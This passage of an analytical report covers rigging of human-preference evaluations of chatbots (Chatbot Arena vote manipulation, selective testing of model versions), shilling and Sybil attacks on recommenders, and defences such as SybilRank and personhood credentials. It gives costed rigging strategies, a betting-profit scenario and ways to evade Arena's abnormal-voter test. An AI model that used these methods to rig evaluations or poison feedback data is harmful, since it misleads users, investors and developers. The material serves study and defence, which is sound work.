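The number of votes an attacker needs depends on how close the neighbouring models are in score and how many votes the target already has. GPT-4o was third, with 77,509 votes, and pushing it down one place took 3,125 false votes. GPT-4o mini was fourth, with 19,307 votes, and 163 were enough. Models at the bottom were much easier to move, though few attackers would have reason to raise a model from 129th to 125th.

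Without any defences, the attacker would pay only the $440 for preparation in every row. Even with a ban on repeated prompts, the attack would probably cost far less than the figures in the last column, because one classifier can work on many prompts. Min and colleagues trained one classifier to tell 25 models apart, using each model's answers to 4,000 prompts. They tested it on real answers from three models on Arena. It recognised 22 to 30 of every 30 answers to prompts it had never seen, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The 100,000 training answers would cost no more than about $200 at Huang and colleagues' price per answer. An attacker with such a classifier could write a new prompt every time for almost nothing.

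The simulation also assumes that Arena shows every model about equally often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. At that rate, an attacker could cast 3,127 votes for a model in about 9,200 interactions instead of 206,000. New models tend to appear most often and have few votes at first, so a model's rank is probably easiest to rig at launch, when the press is also most likely to look.

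### Votes between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most of their prompts. Min and colleagues found a way to use the others, which works because Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can slightly change the rank of a third.

An attacker can help a target model by voting in matches between other models. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote for the rival's opponent lowers the rival's score, and the target may overtake it. The attacker can also vote for models that the target has often beaten, because the target's old wins count for more if those models' scores rise.

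In Min and colleagues' attack, the attacker tries to identify both models in each battle, then works out whether a vote for the first, a vote for the second, a tie or an abstention would help the target model most. One version of the attack refits the scores using the full record of past votes. Another uses only the public leaderboard scores and estimates how a vote would change them.

In an ideal setting where the attacker knew the models' names and nobody else was voting, 20,000 new votes raised the target by about 10 places on average. Voting only in the target's own battles raised it by 4 places. The target still rose by 5 or 6 places when the simulated site never showed it. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their 20,000 votes correspond to 20,000 of Huang and colleagues' interactions.

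The targets were different, so this result doesn't show that the attack was much more powerful than Huang and colleagues'. Min and colleagues' target models ranked about 92nd on average before the attack. Ten places in the lower half of the table may cover a smaller gap in quality than one place near the top, and they bring much less publicity.

A more realistic test gave smaller gains. Min and colleagues built a leaderboard of 25 models from about 23,000 English votes and made the attacker use a classifier to identify the models. An attacker with access to past votes raised the target by about 5 places, and one that used only public scores raised it by about 3. Voting only in the target's own battles raised it by fewer than 2, even though the researchers assumed that this attacker always identified the target correctly. A leaderboard with so few votes is also easier to move than the real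 one.

The difference between 5 places and 3 creates a dilemma for Arena, because publishing some of its votes lets outsiders check the ranking but also helps an attacker calculate which false votes would have the most effect.

### Removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes they could remove from a leaderboard to change which model came first. (They are a separate team from the Huang and colleagues who studied rigging.) Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough. The study did not involve an attacker.

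Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that matter most and then recalculates the scores exactly. The changes it finds are therefore real, though it may miss others. The two votes it removed were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, which ranked second, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those two losses, it moved into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

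This doesn't mean an attacker could normally take first place with two false votes. Attackers can't delete other people's votes or pick the two most influential from 57,477 finished battles. Adding a false win also changes the scores less than removing an upset, because a vote that contradicts the scores moves them more than one that agrees with them. If GPT-4 is expected to beat a weak model 90% of the time, about nine extra wins over that model would offset one loss.

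The attacker could instead fake an upset by voting for a weak model when it is paired with the current leader. Each such vote would affect the scores about as much as one of the removed votes did, so if the top two models were almost level, a handful might be enough to change which one ranks first. But the attacker would have to wait for the right pairing and recognise it. New honest votes would also keep changing such a small gap, so the attacker's lead might disappear within a day.

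The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Other rankings have the same weakness. Huang, Shen and colleagues could change the top-ranked professional basketball team by removing 17 of 109,892 games. The most stable chatbot ranking they tested was MT-bench, where expert annotators had judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements. The use of experts may partly explain this stability, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which made it less likely that two would be almost equal.

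Careless voters can also change a model's rank. Huang, Shen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, and two models moved by up to five places. An unexplained change in rank is therefore weak evidence of rigging.

### Arena's defences and the public record

Both groups of researchers who studied rigging told Arena about the weakness in August and September 2024, before they published. Huang and colleagues then worked with the site on its defences. According to their paper, Arena already used Cloudflare to block bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA.

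In January 2025, Arena said in the paper that it knew of no attempts at manipulation. Arena was in the best position to know, since only its staff could see the full voting records. However, some of its developers co-wrote the paper, so the statement isn't independent. An attack that worked well might also have gone unnoticed.

Neither team submitted false votes to the live site, which would have corrupted a ranking that other people use. Their simulations therefore show how false votes would change the ranking if they got through. They don't measure how many would get through, and outsiders can't tell whether Arena's filters stop most attackers or very few.

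Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, covers which models can appear on the leaderboard, how often the site shows them and how companies can test unreleased ones. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena lists it. The policy doesn't mention bots or false votes, perhaps because Arena prefers not to describe its filters to the people it wants to catch.

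The closest thing to a public incident is an anonymous forum user's claim to have rigged Arena votes and won money betting on the ranking. Other users put the winnings at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena's side replied that a simple script wouldn't get past its protections and that attackers may not notice when the site discards their votes. Winning the bets doesn't prove that the votes counted, because the model might have come first anyway. Nobody outside Arena can check the claim without the voting records.

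### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

A company can raise its score without false votes by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues collected battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and found 27 unnamed models from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google, and another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

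If all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would still differ by chance, because each faced different opponents, prompts and voters. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be about 2 standard errors above the true value (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error).

Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model to Arena twice under different names, without telling the site. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level.

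In its reply to the audit, Arena pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the audit's objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

The reply's stronger point is that lucky votes during testing matter less after a model's release, because Arena keeps collecting votes and the new ones are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If luck added 22 points during testing, an equal number of new votes would cut the bonus to about 11, and nine times as many would cut it to about 2. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage then shrinks to zero.

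Singh and colleagues' own simulation produced much larger gains, but it isn't very reliable. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. Testing more versions should increase the gain, so the two results can't come from the same assumptions. The first requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Arena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily.

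Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that testing similar versions helps a company less than testing independent ones. They studied ordinary benchmarks, where every model answers the same questions and similar models tend to make the same mistakes. In their examples, for a win to count as good evidence of a better model, a company that tested 27 related versions had to beat a competitor by the same margin as one that tested between 5 and 19 independent versions.

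This discount may be smaller on Arena. Two versions of a model aren't tested there on the same prompts or by the same voters, so their chance errors should be mostly independent, even if the models are identical. For example, Singh and colleagues' two copies scored 17 points apart.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark results instead of votes. In 391 of them, the evidence was too weak to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming its maker had done no hidden testing of other versions.

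Real differences between versions persist, unlike those due to luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, each better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so Arena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. Arena says it is good to help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if its voters' preferences are a good guide to what other users need, but a company with 27 tries can fit its model to those voters more closely than a company with one.

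The two sides also disagree about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that Arena had told only some companies about the option. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could take part if there was room, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Neither side was neutral, since most of the audit's authors worked for a company with models on the leaderboard and Arena was defending its own site.

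"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena publish every score, including for abandoned versions, and limit how many versions each company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's 2026 policy does neither. Companies can test as many versions as the site has room for, get the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. But if a company has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the luck from the final score, though the policy doesn't give the number of votes required.

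### Llama 4 and tuning for voters

In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that was tuned for chat and differed from the one the public could download, so the leaderboard showed a score for a model people couldn't use. Singh and colleagues cite this episode when they warn that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one released to the public.

This was gaming because Meta benefited from a good score for one model while releasing another. The voters were presumably honest and did like the chat-tuned model's answers better when they chose them.

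Arena's current policy addresses differences between tested and released models more directly than it addresses private testing. A company that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ or if the release doesn't follow within two weeks. Companies can still choose the system prompt, so they have some room to adjust the model's style for Arena.

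A company could also tune the model it releases to suit Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena prompts. When the researchers trained versions of a model on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little for the model's results on other tasks.

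Arena reasonably objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment can't show for certain how human voters would respond. Still, Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard scores correlate very closely with Arena's ranking, and training a model on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask very likely improves its results with them at least a little.

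Whether this kind of tuning counts as gaming is debatable. A company that learns from Arena that people want shorter explanations, and changes its model to match, improves both its score and its product, but one that learns that voters reward flattery or long lists of bullet points may improve only its score. Arena tries to separate the two with rankings that adjust for the length and style of answers. These adjustments don't stop false votes. In Min and colleagues' simulation, rigging still raised the target by about 4 places on average on a leaderboard corrected for length, though most targets rose by only 1 to 3.

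### Publicity, investment and bets

The companies that make the models have the most to gain, because they can announce a first place. Singh and colleagues report that in November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. They argue that a company is unlikely to produce two leading models in a week unless it is testing several versions at once. The timing fits that explanation, but it isn't evidence of false votes.

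Arena's rankings can also influence decisions about funding, launch dates and marketing, according to AI Directory's summary of a TechCrunch report. A small company looking for money may have a stronger motive to cheat than Google does, since a high rank could be the only thing investors have heard about it. It would also have less to lose if someone found out.

People with no connection to any AI company can make money from the ranking too. Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, has offered bets on which company will have the best AI model. Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31* shows a 2025 market with 1,636 traders and $240,000 in trades. The winner would be the company with the highest score, without the adjustment for style, on Arena's text leaderboard at noon New York time on 31 October. Ties would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically,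 so a bet on Google would pay out if Google tied with xAI for first place.

To see how rigging could be profitable, suppose shares in the second-placed model cost 12 cents each and pay $1 if it is first when the market closes. A trader who spends $2,000 gets about 16,700 shares and profits by about $14,700 if the model wins. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving a model from second to first took 45,000 interactions. With 50 interactions per account, 26 cents per account and the CAPTCHA price invented earlier, the rigging would cost about $760, including preparation. If every new prompt cost $2.20, the rigging would cost about $99,000 and the trader would lose heavily.

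Many of these markets are too small for such a bet. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20*, a 2026 market that also settled on Arena's ranking, shows about $8,000 in trades across four options. The option with a 12% chance had attracted $2,400. A trader who put in another $2,000 would push the price up and earn much less. But some markets are larger. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* lists a market with $1.81 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. If that market also settled on Arena's scores, the profit from a successful attack could have paid for many accounts.

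Unlike a company, a trader needs the false ranking only briefly. If Arena finds the false votes a day later and corrects the scores, a company loses first place and perhaps its reputation, but the trader may already have been paid. Polymarket could make rigging harder by settling bets by a model's average rank over several weeks instead of its rank at noon on one day.

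## Fake profiles in recommender systems and the limits of identity checks

Sites that recommend films, books and products had trouble with false ratings long before people rated chatbots. In a shilling attack, someone opens fake accounts and uses them to submit ratings that promote or demote an item. (A shill is an accomplice who poses as a satisfied customer.) *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) gives two early examples of the motive for such attacks. Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 that it had promoted films with quotes from critics who didn't exist, and some eBay users bought good ratings from other members.

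Most of the research concerns collaborative filtering, which uses other people's ratings to predict how much a user will like an item. A user-based system looks for people with similar tastes, while an item-based system looks for items that appeal to the same people.

### Changing one predicted rating

A user-based system calls the people whose ratings most resemble yours your neighbours. Lam and Riedl's version works as follows:

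predicted rating = your average + sum of w × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average) / sum of w

Here w is the neighbour's similarity to you, and the system ignores anyone with a negative similarity. In this invented example, the site predicts Alice's rating of film X.

| | A | B | C | D | X | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.96 |
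| Cara | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Each fake profile | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.88 |

Alice, Ben and Cara each give 3 stars on average. Ben and Cara both rated X one star below their average, so the site predicts that Alice would give it 2. One fake profile raises the prediction to 2.9, two raise it to 3.3 and three to 3.5. The attacker doesn't need to see Alice's ratings, because the fake profiles give films A to D typical scores, and these are close enough to her ratings for the site to treat the profiles as her neighbours. To demote X, the attacker would give it one star instead of five.

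An item-based system predicts Alice's rating of X from her own ratings of similar films. It treats two films as similar if people tend to rate both above their average or both below it. Ben's and Cara's ratings make X similar to C and D, which Alice disliked, so the system predicts 1.4. A fake profile's ratings can't enter this prediction directly, because the formula averages only Alice's ratings, but they can change which films count as similar to X. Three fake profiles that give five stars to A, B and X and one star to C and D would make X similar to A and B, raising the prediction to 4.5.

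### What the attacker has to know

Most of a fake profile is filler, meaning ratings for items the attacker doesn't care about. The filler determines which real users or items the profile affects. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) compares several kinds of profile by how much the attacker must find out and how many ratings they must enter.

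| Profile | Ratings for other items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random scores around the site's overall average | The overall average |
| Average | Scores around each item's own average | Each item's average |
| Bandwagon | Top scores for a few bestsellers, random scores for the rest | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top scores for items that one group likes, low scores for the rest | What that group likes |

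The average attack is easier than it looks because many sites display the average ratings it relies on. In earlier experiments by Mobasher and colleagues, the attack also worked about as well against a user-based system when the fake profiles rated only a small part of the catalogue.

An attacker can build bandwagon profiles without any data from the site. An author who gives top scores to her own book and to *The Da Vinci Code* will resemble many readers, because so many have rated that novel. Segment profiles suit an attacker who has a particular audience in mind. A children's fantasy writer, for example, would want to reach Harry Potter fans.

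### Measured shifts

Lam and Riedl tested random and average profiles on data from MovieLens, a film recommender that their research group runs. The data contained about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, from unreleased titles to old favourites, and added between 25 and 100 fake users. The table shows the average change in predicted rating, in stars, after adding 100 fake users.

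| Attack | User-based system | Item-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion, random profiles | +0.83 | +0.07 |
| Promotion, average profiles | +1.30 | +0.47 |
| Demotion, random profiles | −0.76 | +0.09 |
| Demotion, average profiles | −0.96 | −0.36 |

Even 25 average profiles raised the user-based predictions by 1.03 stars. The effect on recommendations was larger. The top 40 films recommended to a typical user included 0.57 of the 22 targets before the attack and about 11.5 after 100 average profiles were added. On the item-based system, the most successful promotion raised that number only from 0.24 to about 0.8. Lam and Riedl therefore advised sites to prefer item-based systems, though they couldn't explain why random profiles meant to demote a film slightly raised its predicted rating on the item-based system.

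The 100 fake users in these attacks made up only 1.3% of all users, but each of them rated every film, so together they supplied about 340,000 ratings, a quarter of the new total. Real users had rated about 134 films each. Lam and Riedl made the fake profiles so long because the user-based system discounts similarity between people who have rated few of the same films. They acknowledge that a site could easily spot fake users like these.

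A year later, Mobasher and colleagues found a weakness in the item-based method. They used a smaller MovieLens data set with 943 users and defined horror fans as those who had given four or five stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They then added segment profiles that gave high ratings to horror films and the target. With about nine fake profiles, the target appeared among the horror fans' recommendations much more often than after an average attack. The effect on other users was weaker. An item-based system therefore defends fairly well against someone who wants to reach all users, but a seller would often rather reach the likely buyers.

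New and obscure films were the easiest to promote on the user-based system. Reward models have the same weakness on topics with few honest ratings. Lam and Riedl suggest starting each new item with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films on the site, but the researchers searched hard and found no signs of it.

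### Detectors and disguises

A site can't rely on its overall accuracy to reveal an attack. None of Lam and Riedl's attacks raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 stars. Researchers therefore began to examine individual profiles.

Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise fake profiles built by known attack methods. One sign of a fake profile is an enormous number of ratings, since nobody can watch every film. Other detectors looked for groups of suspiciously similar users. *Shilling Attack Detection* describes one that groups profiles by their filler ratings, which makes sense because an attacker who needs hundreds of filler ratings will probably generate them all by the same rule.

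Attackers can respond by rating fewer items or by disguising the profile. Williams considers adding random noise to the ratings, shifting a fake user's scores up or down, and shifting the score for the target. A disguise usually weakens the attack. If the three fake profiles in Alice's example gave X four stars instead of five, they would raise her predicted rating to 3.1 instead of 3.5.

Williams argues that defenders benefit when attackers depart from the known attacks. Those attacks work well because researchers designed them around the recommendation formulas, so an attacker who departs from them needs more profiles, and a large attack shows up as a sudden change in an item's ratings over time. This argument assumes that researchers already know the most effective attacks. But researchers had not thought of segment profiles when Lam and Riedl recommended item-based systems, and Seminario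 later studied attacks that imitate influential "power users" instead of statistical averages.

Williams also concedes that a detector can't always tell a fake profile from an eccentric person's. This is a problem for recommender systems, because one of the things they do best is help people with unusual tastes find each other.

### Why one person can pass for many

A site could instead try to stop anyone from opening more than one account. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why this is difficult. Douceur was writing about networks in which computers store copies of one another's files. Storing five copies doesn't protect a file if one person is posing as all five holders. He called posing as several people a Sybil attack, and showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can always present many identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources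 and coordination.

Without such an authority, a site has to test newcomers itself. Two accounts can prove that they belong to different people only by doing something that one person couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But someone with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest user can solve 100 puzzles at once and pass for 100 people. If the site makes the puzzles harder, it shuts out the weakest honest users first. The site would also have to test everyone at the same time, or an attacker could solve one puzzle, register, and use the same computer for the next.

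Asking members to vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out fake accounts. If three members' recommendations are enough to join, an attacker who controls three accounts can let in as many more as they like. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can get many fake identities accepted if members test newcomers at different times. With 300 honest members, the attacker can use a different name with each group of three and get 100 identities accepted.

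A chatbot developer is better placed than Douceur's computers, because it runs a central service and can refuse to open an account. But it doesn't know who is behind an account unless an outsider, such as a phone company, bank or government, can tell it. Douceur warns that systems often depend on such outsiders without their designers noticing. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and a change in the allocation rules can ruin the protection. Phone verification similarly depends on phone numbers being hard to get in bulk, but vendors sell access to them for pennies.

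Even a trusted authority has to check that each person registers only once. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way to do this and that in practice it requires a manual or in-person process, which can be slow and expensive. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Looking for fakes in a friendship graph

Friendships give social networks some evidence that Douceur's computers lacked. Anyone can open a thousand fake accounts, but persuading real people to befriend them is harder. If fake accounts have few links to real ones, a random walk that starts at a real account and moves from friend to friend will probably stay among real accounts for a while. SybilGuard, an early detector based on this idea, compares large numbers of such walks. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos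 and colleagues (2012) developed SybilRank, which needs less computation.

SybilRank starts with accounts that staff have checked by hand and gives each an equal amount of "trust". In every round, each account divides its trust equally among its friends. The process stops after a small number of rounds, before the trust spreads evenly. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts don't gain an advantage, and ranks the accounts by the result, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

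Suppose that fakes hold 10% of the friendship links on a network, but only one in a thousand of the real users' links leads to a fake. After 20 rounds, about 2% of the trust has reached the fakes (0.999^20 is about 0.98), which gives them about a fifth of the average trust per link. If one in 50 of the real users' links led to a fake, up to a third of the trust would have reached the fakes, and the method would no longer separate the two groups.

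Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, which had about 11 million users. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. Moving up the list, they then checked a random sample of 100 accounts from each group of 50,000. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. By contrast, only about 5% of the accounts that users reported to Tuenti were fake. They estimate that staff could find 180,000 fakes in about 570 hours with SybilRank, compared with 10,300 hours using users' reports.

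Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the proportion of fakes dropped quickly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked higher. Tuenti did not let the researchers publish its estimate of the total number of fakes on the network, so outsiders can't tell what share SybilRank missed. Tuenti was also unusual in admitting new users only by invitation, which linked every fake account to at least one other. On Renren, a Chinese social network, 70% of the fakes found in an earlier study had no links to other fakes, according to Cao and colleagues.

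Other researchers soon challenged the assumption that fakes have few real users as friends. *Social Turing Tests* describes realistic fake accounts that befriend real users and escape most automated detection. *Íntegro* (2015) describes a detector that tries to allow for this by predicting which real users are likely to accept a fake's request. When Boshmaf and his co-authors (2016) deployed it on Tuenti, its precision (the share of flagged accounts that really were fake) was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been 10% or less wherever the gap was that large. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 90%, unless the two tests covered different parts of the ranking or attackers changed their behavior between them.

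Besides the links between accounts, Facebook can see which people a new user tries to befriend and how those people respond. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a method that uses this information to detect fake accounts. Given one fake and one real new user, SybilEdge ranked the fake as more suspicious more than 90% of the time, even when they had sent only a few friend requests.

### What carries over to chatbots

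A chatbot trained on ratings is open to shilling, as a film site is, because both adapt to input from the public and attackers "cannot be readily distinguished from ordinary users", as Mobasher and colleagues put it in *An analysis of attack models and algorithm robustness* (2007). But most tools for catching fake profiles rely on data that a chatbot developer doesn't have.

ChatGPT users don't befriend one another, so SybilRank has no friendship graph to analyze. A developer could instead link accounts that share a payment card, a device or an internet address. Cao and colleagues mention BotGraph, which caught automated webmail accounts partly from the addresses their controllers used. But a friendship with a real person is evidence that an account is real, whereas a shared address is evidence that two accounts belong together, and weak evidence if the address belongs to a university.

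Chatbot users also rarely rate the same answer. The average film in Lam and Riedl's data had 294 ratings, so one unusual rating stood out. Most chatbot answers get no ratings at all. A developer can compare a rating with ratings of similar answers, or with a model's prediction, but both comparisons are less certain. Arena is closer to a film site in this respect, because its votes all concern a limited number of models.

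The lack of shared items also makes the attacker's work simpler. In a film recommender, a fake profile needs filler ratings so that the system will match it with real users who have similar tastes. A chatbot developer pools everyone's ratings to train a single model, so a false thumbs-up can affect all users without any filler. The attacker needs innocent ratings only to avoid detection, or to build a good record if the developer gives more weight to raters who have one.

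A reward model also generalises more widely from each judgement than a recommender does. Lam and Riedl's attacks changed the results for the target films but barely affected the site's overall accuracy, whereas false ratings that favour one brand of mattress might also change a chatbot's answers about pillows or back pain. Lam and Riedl's advice about new films seems to apply to chatbots too. A developer could pay trusted annotators to judge answers on topics that few users rate, where a handful of false ratings would otherwise form a majority.

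Wrongly flagging an honest user also causes fewer problems for a chatbot developer than for a site that suspends accounts. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank to guide human inspectors instead of suspending accounts automatically, because real users react badly when a site suspends them by mistake. A chatbot developer can ignore a suspicious rating without closing the account, and an honest user would never know. The risk is that the developer would then get no complaints from users whose ratings it wrongly discarded.

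### Payment, age, phones and devices

Without a friendship graph, a developer has to rely mostly on making accounts harder to get. It could count only the ratings of paying customers. In the hypothetical attack that needed 400 accounts, phone codes cost $104. Subscriptions at $20 per account would cost $8,000, unless the attacker had stolen cards or found a free trial. That would deter a prankster and perhaps a small marketing firm. But people who pay for a chatbot probably use it more, and for different things, than people who don't, so the developer would be training a model for all its users on the preferences of the paying ones.

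Accepting feedback only from accounts at least a month old costs honest users no money. It stops an attacker in a hurry, such as one who wants to influence an update due tonight, but not a patient one. It also excludes new users, who may notice faults that regular users have learned to work around.

A developer could also accept ratings from only one account per device. Douceur cites a system that ties each computer to a secret key built into its hardware, which relies on the manufacturer to give each machine only one key. An attacker then needs a separate machine for each account, or a way to imitate one. People who share a family tablet or a library computer could submit ratings from only one account on that device. Device checks also require the developer to collect identifying details that it can use to track people.

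These checks do little if a developer learns from behaviour that takes no effort to produce. For this reason, Williams considers CAPTCHAs useless for recommenders that learn from usage logs. Payment or age limits could still apply to a coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions, but only if the developer excludes unverified accounts from the training data, and those accounts may supply most of it.

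### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a proposed digital token that an issuer would give each person only once, after a check such as inspecting their passport or scanning their eyes. Cryptography would let the holder prove to a website that they had a valid credential without revealing their name. The site would receive a code that stayed the same on every visit, so it could detect when someone tried to open a second account. Another site would receive a different code, so the two sites couldn't compare records.

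This is a version of Douceur's trusted authority with more privacy. Its main benefit would be to make rating limits effective. If accounts cost 26 cents, an attacker who wanted 20,000 ratings could get around a limit of 50 per account by buying 400 accounts for $104. With a limit of 50 per person, the attacker would have to recruit 400 people.

Some attackers could get around identity checks by buying or renting real people's credentials, especially where a few dollars is a lot of money, and the issuer would have trouble noticing. A holder could also let an AI agent use the credential, which proves only that a person once passed the check, not that a person is reading the answers now. Nor would the checks stop 4,000 real people from agreeing to vote down a chatbot's answers, since each of them would have a valid credential.

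The privacy protection is also weaker for chatbots than for many other sites. A developer that stores a rating usually stores the conversation too, and people tell chatbots about their health, jobs and marriages. These details can identify someone even if the credential doesn't. Users would also have to trust the issuer and the developer not to combine their records. Those who don't trust them may stop rating, and they probably have the most sensitive questions.

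Other people couldn't get a credential. Many refugees and poor people have no passport, and some countries might have no issuer that the developer accepts. These people could still use the chatbot, but their ratings wouldn't count, and the developer often already has little feedback on their languages and problems.

An identity check can make an attack easier if it drives away honest raters. Williams warns that extra steps drive users away from systems that depend on their input, and chatbot users already rate few messages. On a topic where 70% of 20 honest raters prefer one answer, an attacker needs nine false ratings to reverse the scores. If the check drives away half of the honest raters, the attacker needs only five. A check that halves the honest ratings must therefore make each false rating roughly twice as hard to submit to keep the attack as difficult as before.

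## How abnormal raters are detected

Once an account exists, a developer can still examine how it rates, but abnormal ratings are hard to identify because honest people often disagree. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students to judge a sample of battles again, using a search engine to check the facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Someone who clicked at random would agree with the students about half the time, ignoring ties. A random clicker is therefore only two or three times as likely as an ordinary visitor to disagree with them on any one battle, so a detector needs many ratings from one account or a pattern across many accounts.

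### One rater against the crowd

Chiang and colleagues' test compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If a vote for the first model counts as 0 and a vote for the second as 1, each new vote gets the value

p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high) / (1 + number of past votes)

If 20% of past voters chose the second model, another vote for it gets a p of about 0.2. The test then combines the values for all of a user's votes so far:

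M = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pⱼ)

A large M means that the user has often voted against the crowd. The site compares M with a threshold that rises with the number of votes. It does this at five random points in the user's first 100 votes, so that users cannot behave well only when they are checked.

Suppose someone casts 20 votes, each for a model that only 20% of earlier voters preferred. Each vote adds 3.2 to M, bringing it to 64. After 20 votes, the stricter of the two thresholds that Chiang and colleagues tried is 60, so the test just flags this person. If the same person votes that way in only 10 battles and sides with the majority in the other 10, M reaches at most 37 and the test does not flag them.

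The formula can also miss two kinds of attack. First, a vote for the first model always gets a p of 1 and adds nothing, so an attacker whose target came first in every pair would never raise M, unless the site also ran the test the other way round. Second, the threshold rises by more than 2 per vote on average, while a vote adds more than 2 only if fewer than about 37% of earlier voters made the same choice. An attacker can therefore promote a model indefinitely without being flagged, in battles that it wins at least 37% of the time. On Arena's scale, those are battles against any opponent less than about 94 points ahead, which probably includes most of the rivals the attacker wants to overtake.

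Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 abnormal users, whom they had picked out by hand, and 25 normal ones. The conference version of *Chatbot Arena* gives the results for both settings:

| Setting | Abnormal users caught | Normal users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Loose | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The paper calls this a 90% true positive rate, which is misleading because the strict setting caught 52% of the abnormal users. The 90% seems to refer to the share of flagged users who were abnormal (13 of 14), which is high partly because half of the sample was abnormal.

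The abnormal users were also easy cases. They had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, so they were probably bored or running a script, and nothing suggests that they wanted to promote a particular model. The users the test missed were those who behaved abnormally only some of the time, as a sensible attacker would. The normal users had each cast at least 50 votes, while the average in Arena's released records is 3.5, so most accounts would never cast enough votes for the test to work.

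Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, list the test among Arena's quality controls. The site described in *SciArena* (2025), where users compare answers about scientific literature, also adopted it. Both sites count each internet address as one user for the test, so a whole university can look like one inconsistent rater, and an attacker can get a clean record by changing address.

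### Attackers who copy the ranking

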